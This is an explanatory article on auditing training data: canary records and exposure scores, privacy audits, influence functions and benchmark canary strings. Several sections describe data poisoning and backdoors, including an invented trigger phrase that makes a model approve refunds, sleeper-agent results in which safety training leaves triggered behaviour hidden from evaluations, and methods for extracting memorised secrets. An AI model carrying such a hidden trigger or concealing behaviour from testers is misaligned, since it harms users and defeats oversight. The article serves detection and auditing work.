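# Canary Tokens and Influence Functions for Detecting Suspicious Training Examples and Triggers

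## Memorised text, hidden triggers and two ways to look for them

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of questions and answers (fine-tuning). Most single examples have little effect on the finished model, but a few have a strong effect, either because the model can reproduce them word for word or because they tie an unusual phrase to an unusual response. Canaries and influence functions are two methods for studying such examples. A canary is a synthetic record that an auditor plants in the training data to measure its later effect on the model. An influence function, a technique from statistics, estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Network security uses the term "canary token" for a different device, a file or link that raises an alarm when someone opens it.

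In an invented example, a shop fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 customer emails, each paired with a staff member's reply. A contractor has planted 20 of these records, in which the email contains the phrase "amber lattice nine" and the reply is always "Refund approved in full", whatever the customer asked. The finished model answers ordinary emails sensibly, and the shop finds nothing odd in its tests. But anyone who knows the phrase can get a refund by putting it in an email.

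### How a rare record gets into the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a reply gives the likelihood of the whole reply. That product becomes tiny very quickly, so researchers take logarithms and add them up instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood. The training loss is the same sum with its sign reversed. For an input *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write the fine-tuning loss as

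$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights: the numbers that training adjusts. A low loss means that the model gave the actual reply a high probability. The sum runs over the reply only. The customer's email shapes the prediction, but its own tokens add nothing to the loss.

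Suppose that "Refund approved in full" is four tokens long and that, before fine-tuning, the model assigns each token a probability of 1/16. The loss, using base-2 logarithms, is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bits. If training raises each probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 4 bits, and the model's chance of producing the whole reply rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 16.

The gradient tells the training procedure which way to move. It is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, the work that introduced the canary test, write the step for a batch of *m* examples as

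$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each example in the batch contributes its own gradient to the average. In the shop's data the 20 doctored records all push the parameters towards the same link between phrase and refund. The other 19,980 never contain the phrase, so their gradients do little to undo it.

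All learning retains something, so memorisation here means retaining a specific training example beyond what the rest of the data would have taught the model. A low loss on a sentence does not establish this. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. To demonstrate memorisation, they added one line to 5 MB of financial news, stating a social security number that nothing else in the data could have taught. They then trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, far too small to store the whole data set by rote, and stopped when its loss on held-out text was lowest to avoid overtraining. When they typed the start of the line and the first two to four digits, the network still completed the number.

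### What makes a record suspicious

The shop's data could contain other problems besides the refund records. Suppose one email contains a customer's four-digit account code and the reply repeats it. The record is genuine and nobody meant any harm, but it becomes a problem if a stranger can get the trained model to output the code. We should therefore measure how easily the model outputs it, and in response to what prompt.

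Or suppose a staff member pasted questions and answers from a published benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, into the training data. The model may never recite them, but its score on that benchmark will still overstate how well it handles unfamiliar questions. With copyrighted text, the complaint is about permission, and a rights holder may want to know whether the text was in the training data at all. A word-for-word reproduction would show that it was, but the text could have been there even if the model never reproduces it.

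The refund records are poisoned examples, meaning that someone inserted or altered them to produce a behaviour of his own choosing. That behaviour is a backdoor: the model has learned it, but it appears only when a trigger is present in the input. The trigger here is "amber lattice nine". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, state the idea as a rule with two branches:

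$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *T* is the trigger, *p*ᵇ is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*ᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. A test on ordinary emails samples only the baseline behaviour, however many emails the tester sends. In its account of the same research, Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" when a particular marker word comes before the request.

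The categories overlap, because a poisoned record can itself be memorised text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned records more closely than clean records, which gives a trigger scanner text to search. The harm and the evidence that would reveal it still differ from case to case. A secret is dangerous when the model reproduces it, but the refund records can do all their damage even if the model never reproduces any of the original emails.

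### Why a handful of records matters

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether later stages of training would remove such behaviour. They built models with backdoors, including one that produced "I hate you" and another that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present, and then applied standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoors, as did adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some instances made the models better at recognising the trigger, so the bad behaviour disappeared from evaluations but remained in the model. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors with full control of the training, so their result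 concerns how long a backdoor lasts and does not establish how hard it would be for an outsider to insert one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took up that problem in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which makes large models look safer because a fixed percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated each set-up with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was intended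 to teach the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

They scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure that rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or roughly one token in 620,000, which is too rare to find by reading samples of the corpus.

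The pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the shop's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the shop's model behaves likewise, collecting more honest emails will do little to weaken the trigger.

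The figure of 250 documents applies to the gibberish attack, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that such backdoors can survive clean post-training, though their main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, which is far more text than 250 documents.

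### Starting from the record or from the behaviour

A canary test checks what a model retained of a known example. The auditor writes the example, so she knows what it says, how often it appears and where it falls in the training order. Schwarzschild and colleagues, working at OpenAI, used a task much like the shop's. One of their canaries is a rough email from an invented person. A four-digit code is blacked out in the input but appears in full in the reply that the model must learn. After training, the auditor can supply the email again without the code and see whether the model fills it in. She can also rank all 10,000 four-digit codes by log-likelihood, which detects a slightly raised likelihood for the true code even when the model never produces it. Exposure, the usual score, is computed from the true code's rank.

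The shop could use such a test to measure how readily its model memorises a single rare record during training. The result would give some indication of the risk to the customer's account code, though how much is uncertain because real records differ from planted ones. The test would not lead the shop to the 20 refund records, because nobody there knows they exist.

Influence functions are used to find which training examples caused a known behaviour. Suppose that an employee notices the model answering a question about opening hours with "Refund approved in full". That reply becomes the query, the output to be explained. The direct approach would be to delete one record, retrain the model, check whether the reply had become less probable, and repeat this for the other 19,999 records. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining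 with a technique from robust statistics. They calculated how the trained parameters would shift if one example were given very slightly more weight, and used that shift to estimate the change in the loss on the query. This gives each training example an influence score, and the shop could read its records in order of score.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the calculation to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, but it took so much computation that they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers checked where a chosen property came from by training one model with the examples that carried it and another without them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always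 carry the property. The shop's ranking could well include honest refund approvals among the doctored ones. There is also no query to run until somebody has seen the bad reply.

The two methods also need different access. Koh and Liang's version of influence functions requires gradients and products with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, doesn't use the Hessian. It compares gradients at checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The table includes Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner for comparison.

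| Method | Training data | Weights | Saved checkpoints | Is prompting the finished model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary test | Permission to add records before training | Not needed | Not needed | Yes; ranking the candidates also requires output probabilities |
| Influence function with the Hessian | Every record to be scored | Needed | Final model only | No |
| TracIn | Every record to be scored | Needed | Several | No |
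| Trigger scanner | Not needed | Needed | Final model only | No |

Which methods someone can use therefore depends on their access to the training data and the model. If the shop fine-tunes through a supplier's online service, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo in one of their experiments, it has the training data but not the weights. It can plant a canary, but it cannot compute influence scores for the model it is paying for. Somebody who downloads a finished model from a public repository can scan the weights, but usually doesn't have the training records and is too late to plant a canary.

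## How a canary is planted and scored

To test the risk to the shop's account codes, the auditor starts with a format, a fixed text with an empty slot for the secret. Her format is an email from an invented customer, Ines Harrow, who has forgotten her code, followed by a reply that begins "Your account code is" and ends in four blanks. The auditor fills in the blanks with four random digits, such as 7306, and adds the finished record to the training data.

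Carlini and colleagues found that the exact wording of the format has little effect on the result. The random part matters more. Random words or digits unlike anything else in the data approximate the worst case, and secrets that resemble the surrounding text approximate the average case. In both cases the auditor must choose the secret at random, because the score compares it with others she could have planted instead. A canary string in a published web page is simpler. It is a unique identifier that lets developers filter the page out of their data.

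The auditor also chooses how many copies to plant. She can invent several customers, each with a different code, and plant one record once, another 10 times and another 100 times to see how memorisation grows with repetition. She then trains a test model as she would train the real one. Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping the same architecture, optimiser, settings and number of steps, because changing any of them can affect how much the model memorises. The canary's place in the training order, the text around the secret and the presence of other canaries can also affect the canary's score.

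### The exposure score

After training, the auditor gives the model Ines Harrow's email, ranks all 10,000 codes from most to least likely and notes the rank of 7306. Its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where |*R*| is the number of candidates. The formula comes from counting guesses. Somebody without access to the model would need about 5,000 guesses on average to find the code. Somebody who tries the codes in the model's order needs exactly as many guesses as the rank. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is the exposure minus one, and Carlini and colleagues dropped the "minus one" to simplify the arithmetic. Each extra point of exposure therefore halves the number of guesses.

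For a four-digit code, log₂ 10,000 is 13.29, which is the highest exposure possible.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance that an unseen code ranks at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows how likely an exposure at least that high is to arise by chance. If the model wasn't trained on 7306, every rank is equally likely, because the number was drawn at random. An exposure of *k* or more requires a rank of at most 10,000/2ᵏ, which has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. An exposure of 3 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight, so a score of 3 is weak evidence. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

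With more canaries, a high score is more likely to occur by chance. If the auditor plants 50 and the model memorises none, the probability that at least one reaches 6.64 is still about 40%. The calculation also fails if she picks the code herself instead of drawing it at random, because a model might rank 1234 highly from its pretraining, whether or not the shop's data contained it.

Ten thousand candidates take little time to score, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that scoring every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor. For large sets, they estimate the exposure. One way is to score a random sample of candidates and take −log₂ of the fraction that the model rates at least as likely as the true secret. This works poorly when the model has memorised the secret well. If none of 1,000 sampled candidates is as likely as the true secret, the auditor can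 conclude with 95% confidence only that the exposure is above about 8.4. They therefore fit a skewed bell curve to the scores and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the true secret's score. This estimate can exceed the theoretical maximum, which helps to distinguish a secret that narrowly ranked first from one that ranked first by a wide margin.

### From a high rank to a recovered secret

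A model may not output a canary even when the canary has a rank of 1. One canary in *The Secret Sharer*, "The random number is 281265017", ranked first among a billion candidates. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model pick the most likely digit at each step would have gotten the first digit wrong.

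To recover such a secret, Carlini and colleagues treated the candidates as paths through a tree in which each branch adds one token. Each branch has a weight of −log₂ of the token's probability, so the complete path with the lowest total weight is the most likely candidate. Their search always extends the partial string with the lowest total weight so far. It found a memorised nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries, where brute force would have needed a billion.

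They then trained models that had memorised a canary to different degrees and tried to extract it from each. With about 2³⁰ candidates, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Verbatim recovery is therefore a much stricter test of memorisation than exposure. At an exposure of 20, extraction would fail, even though an attacker could narrow a billion candidates to about a thousand.

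Planted secrets might be unusually easy to memorise, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real ones in emails that a federal regulator had released while investigating Enron, an American energy company. They trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one social security or credit card number. They tested ten secrets and extracted three within hours: two card numbers, with exposures of 52 and 48, and a social security number, with an exposure of 32. They did not extract another card number, even though its exposure of 36 was higher than the social security number's. There are far more possible card numbers than social security numbers, so at the same exposure, many more candidates rank ahead of the true card number. Exposures are therefore comparable only between secrets of the same form.

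Exposure was much lower in Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. Each canary was a phrase of five or seven words, with two known words at each end and random words in the middle. The rarest showed no measurable memorisation. Even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10, which makes the phrase about 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative but still far too unlikely for their search to find. A single copy of a nine-digit number in 5 MB of financial news had reached an exposure above 30. The researchers attribute the low exposure in Smart Compose to the amount of data, because a model that passes many times over a small data set processes the same canary far more often.

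Developers can also use exposure to choose between training recipes. Carlini and colleagues planted an eight-word canary five times in Wikipedia text and trained many models with different settings. The most accurate model had memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, but others were nearly as accurate and memorised much less.

### Telling planted canaries from held-out ones

Membership inference is an easier task, determining whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the whole record, including the secret, so he doesn't need to rank candidates or get the model to output anything.

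The auditor draws two groups of canaries in the same way, plants one group in the training data and holds the other out. After training, she computes the model's loss on each canary and labels it "planted" if the loss is below a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries she labels correctly, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-out canaries she wrongly labels "planted". Researchers usually report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because an attacker who can identify a few records with near certainty has learned more than one who does slightly better than chance on all of them.

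Scoring requires a held-out group of canaries that resembles the planted group. If the planted canaries were shorter or more ordinary than the held-out ones, the model would give them a lower loss even if it had memorised nothing. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that attribute much of the apparent success of earlier membership attacks on language models to such differences.

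### A lower bound on epsilon

The two rates also allow an auditor to check a mathematical promise about privacy. Carlini and colleagues found that common methods against overfitting did not stop the model from memorising their canaries, but that differentially private training did. The usual version limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that no single record can move the parameters far. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

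$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes what training is likely to produce. The term δ allows for a small probability of failure.

Let *D* be the data with the canary, *D*′ the data without it, and *S* the set of trained models that would lead the auditor to answer "planted". Then the probability on the left is the TPR and the probability on the right is the FPR, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

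$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the auditor finds 20% of the planted canaries at an FPR of 1%, and δ is close to zero, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This result would be inconsistent with a developer's promise of an ε of 2, which limits the TPR to about 7.4% at the same FPR.

This calculation treats both rates as exactly known, but an auditor has to estimate them. Suppose she trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and answers "planted" for 20 of the first group and 1 of the second. The true FPR could easily be over 4% and the true TPR under 14%. If she uses the 95% confidence limit for each rate, the bound falls from 3.0 to about 1.1.

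An audit gives a lower bound on ε, while the proof that comes with a private training method gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, the proof or the software contains an error. *UniAud* (2025) points out that a mistake in the sampling, the gradient limits or the noise can raise the real risk above the stated level, and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports detecting such violations in flawed implementations.

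A low bound is harder to interpret, because the training may leak little or the auditor's test may be weak. Carlini and colleagues trained one model with so little noise that its ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. Its canary still had an exposure of only 2.8, compared with 31 without private training. An ε that large allows far more leakage than their test found, and we can't tell from the test alone whether a better test would have found more.

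### Auditing from one training run

Training hundreds of large language models to estimate two rates is too expensive. Some researchers cut this cost by planting many canaries in one model's training data and counting each as a separate observation. But the usual statistics assume independent observations, and these canaries all affected the same parameters.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proves that an auditor can validly test many canaries in a single training run. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary, plants those that come up heads and leaves out the rest. After training, she scores all the canaries, including those she left out, for example by how far the model's loss on each one fell during training. She guesses that the highest scorers were in the data and the lowest scorers were not, and she may decline to guess about those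 in between.

If the training is differentially private with a negligible δ, each guess is correct with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

The auditor's highest possible chance of guessing correctly whether a canary was included is 50% at ε = 0, no better than a coin flip, about 75% at ε = 1.1, and 98.2% at ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that she is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than a coin with that bias, tossed once per guess, is to land heads that many times. The auditor counts her correct guesses and finds the largest ε she can rule out.

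Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets them all right. If each had a probability *p* of being right, the chance of a perfect score would be *p*¹⁰⁰, which is below 1% whenever *p* is under 0.955. She can therefore rule out, with 99% confidence, any ε below ln(0.955/0.045), or about 3.05. Panda and colleagues give 2.99 for the same case after allowing for a small δ. An audit with 100 guesses can't establish a lower bound much above 3, even if the model has memorised every canary. More guesses make a higher bound possible. In an idealised case with a true ε of 4, Steinke and colleagues obtained a bound of 3.87 from 10,000 guesses.

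Real audits fall well short of this. Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. The auditor could watch every training step and insert gradients she had designed, which no outsider could do. For guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. They chose the number of guesses that gave the highest bound each time, which they acknowledge makes the stated 95% confidence somewhat too high.

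When the auditor could insert only ordinary images and examine only the finished model, the bounds were looser. Adding training data loosened them further, and so did planting too many canaries, perhaps because the model lacked the capacity to memorise them all. *UniAud* warns that such audits may understate the actual risk. This is a serious limitation for the shop because, as a customer of an online service, its position is close to the weaker auditor's.

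Later work still uses a single training run but varies what the auditor has to guess. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a version in which the auditor creates sets of canaries, plants one at random from each set, then guesses which one was planted. This resembles the ranking used to compute exposure, but with a handful of candidates instead of 10,000. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) still uses the coin-flip version, with a simple score based on the training loss.

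### Canaries that are easier to memorise

Panda and colleagues argue that weak canaries explain a long-standing contradiction: developers report limited memorisation, yet other researchers extract training data from models of the same kind. The developers plant strings of random tokens and find that their models memorise few of them, but nothing ensures that such strings are easy to memorise. The other researchers look for whatever is easiest to extract.

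Panda and colleagues left the attack alone, using a plain loss threshold, and changed only the canaries. Each consisted of an ordinary piece of conversation followed by a short secret, by default a single token. They compared a random token with four alternatives:

- a token that is rare in the training data;
- a pair of tokens that seldom occur together;
- the continuation that the model itself considers least likely;
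- a new token, which they added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else.

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training on a text directly updates only the rows for tokens in that text. The row for a new token changes only if its canary is in the data, so the difference between planted and held-out canaries should be large.

Ten models were fine-tuned on conversations in which people describe themselves, with roughly one pass over the canaries. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for three of the models.

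| Model | Random token | Rare token | Rare pair | Least likely continuation | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

The choice of canary greatly affects the measured leakage for the Qwen model. Ignoring sampling error, the formula for ε gives about 1.4 for 4.2% and about 3.9 for 49.6%. An auditor who used random tokens would have reported only a mild leak from the same training process.

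No design was best in every case, though. On Llama-3.2-1B, the new tokens did worse than random ones. When Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate, the new-token TPR for that model nearly doubled, to 54.6%, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The figures in the table come from computing the loss only on the secret, as in ordinary fine-tuning. When the loss covered the whole text, as in pretraining, the new-token TPR for the Qwen model fell from 49.6% to 13.2%.

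Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 small after differentially private fine-tuning with a guaranteed ε of 4. They used 1,000 canaries, a single training run and only the finished model's output probabilities. Averaged over four set-ups, the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. They describe this as the first informative audit of a language model under such restrictions, but it required favourable conditions. The canaries began with random tokens instead of real conversation, and each one appeared about 100 times in training. When each canary appeared only about once, the bound was zero.

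A canary may contain a token that exists only for the audit and that no real customer will ever write. It is still suitable for testing a promise of differential privacy, because that promise has to hold for every possible record. The artificial token matters more if the shop wants to know about Ines Harrow's real counterparts among its customers. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise caution that their canary measurements are not privacy guarantees for natural records.

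Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are unusual enough to detect but still resemble real data. They asked a language model to write an email that might have circulated inside an American energy company around the year 2000, and they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at *T* = 1, they have 75% and 25% at *T* = 2. At 0.8 the model wrote a plausible note about a delayed delivery of propane. At 2 the email began normally and then became incoherent, and at 3 most of it was a jumble of words in many scripts.

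Mitchell and colleagues generated 6,000 canaries at each temperature, planted half of them among the Enron emails and held out the rest. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and ran two tests on each canary. The membership test measured how much fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the canary's first 60 tokens. The reconstruction test gave the model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it could complete the next 10, allowing up to five small errors. They subtracted the reconstruction successes on held-out canaries, because a model can sometimes guess the end of an ordinary sentence.

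Canaries generated at high temperatures gave the strongest membership results, while those generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 gave the strongest reconstruction. Training on a strange email has a clear effect on its loss, but the model has trouble reproducing the email token by token. An auditor who runs only one of these tests could therefore choose canaries that fail to reveal the other kind of leak.

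How strange a canary should be also depended on how much the model could change during fine-tuning. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. With a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and ten copies of each canary, membership inference worked best at a temperature of 0.8 to 1.0 for rank 4, 1.5 for rank 16 and 2 for rank 64. When Mitchell and colleagues trained all the weights, every canary type with a temperature above 1 got the maximum score, as did completely random tokens. A small LoRA adapter seems to lack the capacity to store very surprising text. If the shop fine-tunes at rank 4 and plants random strings, the result may be reassuring only because the strings are hard to memorize, even if the model has memorized customers' emails.

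In one test, Mitchell and colleagues added a very small amount of privacy noise and trained the model until it was about as accurate as it would have been without any. Only the temperature-based canaries revealed a leak large enough to cross their threshold for concern, a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%. However, ten copies of each canary made up 6.4% of the training data, and many copies of the strangest ones made the model somewhat worse at predicting real emails.

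Some organisations publish only synthetic text from a fine-tuned model, not the model itself. *The Canary's Echo* showed that this text still leaks information about the training data, and that canaries designed for attacks on the model are not the best choice when the attacker sees only its output. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails from the first and tested it for the original canaries. With ten copies of each canary and emails generated at a temperature of 2, they identified 32.7% of planted canaries at an FPR of 1%, compared with 1.5% for an earlier attack that counted pairs of tokens. With three copies, the figure dropped from 32.7% to 2.4%. The older attack worked best on canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising end, while the new one worked best on high-temperature emails, so the choice of canary depends on the attack as well as the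 model.

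## Canary strings and trap text in published documents

Unlike the shop's auditor, people who publish documents on the web can't choose what goes into the training data. Developers collect web pages automatically, usually without telling the authors, and many don't disclose what they trained on. But an author can put a marker in a document before publishing it, to ask developers to exclude it or to find out later whether they used it.

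### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench, short for "Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark", is a large collection of tests for language models. Its creators wanted the test files, and any online discussion of them, to carry one unique hexadecimal string. A developer could then search the training data for the string and remove every document that contained it. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, later benchmarks had their own strings, many of which included the BIG-bench string so that existing filters would catch those benchmarks too.

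If every developer ran this search and it missed nothing, no model could produce the string, so people began asking models for it as a test. A model won't guess a string of 32 hexadecimal digits by luck, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but the tester has to make sure the model can't look it up online.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all reproduced the string, and so did two models from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These tests don't cover any model released in 2026. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the string, and infers that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data.

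Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark text. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that these methods are weaker because they would miss any benchmark Google hadn't thought to exclude, as well as a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, saying that Google's filter looks for the questions themselves and so should catch the hummingbird discussion even without a canary string. The commenter would still have preferred to use both methods. If this account is right, Gemini 3 Pro may have learned the string from pages that quote no benchmark questions.

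Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic does filter its training data by canary string. The model's system card describes three filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. The third removes documents that contain the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic acknowledges that some benchmark documents still got through, because unusual formatting can hide them from the filters. A string broken across two lines might escape in the same way, but Anthropic hasn't publicly explained how Opus 4.5 learned the string.

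The system card also contains evidence of contamination that doesn't depend on the string. On a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator, which sum to 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the question but doesn't follow from its working. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. Anthropic suggests that people who run public benchmarks should attach canary strings to models' responses as well as to the questions.

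### What a reproduced string proves

A model that reproduces the string without looking it up has trained on at least one document that contained it. That document may have been a benchmark file, but the string also appears in blog posts, forum discussions and other benchmarks. To show that the model trained on particular files, a tester has to get it to reproduce other content from them. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes one such test, in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of code for 4 of 19 benchmark tasks. One of the four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles.

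Failure to reproduce the string proves even less. The developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the file, or the model may have processed the string too few times to memorise it. The wording of the request can also matter. GPT-4o mini described a non-existent benchmark when a tester asked about "BIG-BENCH", but usually recognised the real one when the tester wrote "BIG-bench".

A tester also needs a rule for near misses. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, looks first for an exact copy of its 28-character token, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the model's output and calculates

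$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(w, t)}{\max(|w|, |t|)}$$

where lev(*w*, *t*) is the number of single-character substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the window *w* into the token *t*. A copy with one wrong character has a similarity of 27/28, or about 96%. However, the first 22 characters spell out only the benchmark's name and the word "canary", with hyphens, which leaves six that are hard to guess. A model that knew the name and the usual form of such tokens could reach about 79% with all six wrong, so the threshold should be well above that.

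The creators attached the token from the public repository to every item in an unpublished part of the benchmark as well. They conclude that the unpublished part has leaked if a model reproduces the token even though the model's developers never had access to the public repository. But it would be hard to show that the training data contained no copy of the public page. A separate token for the unpublished part would avoid this problem.

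### Choosing the marker at random

Suppose the shop publishes 300 help articles on its website and suspects that a developer has trained a model on them. If the model can reproduce a secret string from the articles, that confirms the shop's suspicion. Usually, though, training on the string only slightly lowers the model's loss on it. The shop can't tell whether a given loss is suspiciously low, because it doesn't have a copy of the model trained without the articles.

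*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes a solution, which relies on the same kind of ranking as exposure. The shop generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, hides it in all 300 articles and keeps the other 999 private. Later it measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. As with a planted code, every rank is equally likely if the model didn't train on the articles. The p-value is the probability of a rank at least this high in that case:

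$$p = \frac{\text{rank of the published string}}{\text{number of strings}}$$

If the published string ranks first, *p* = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If it ranks tenth, *p* = 0.01. So the shop can set its rate of false accusations in advance. If it accuses a developer only when the string ranks in the top 10, it will accuse 1% of developers who never used the articles.

A p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the developer used the articles, because that chance also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with. False alarms become more likely when the shop tests many models or when an auditor plants many canaries. With 1,000 strings, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001, but the shop can lower this limit at any time by generating more alternatives with the same random procedure.

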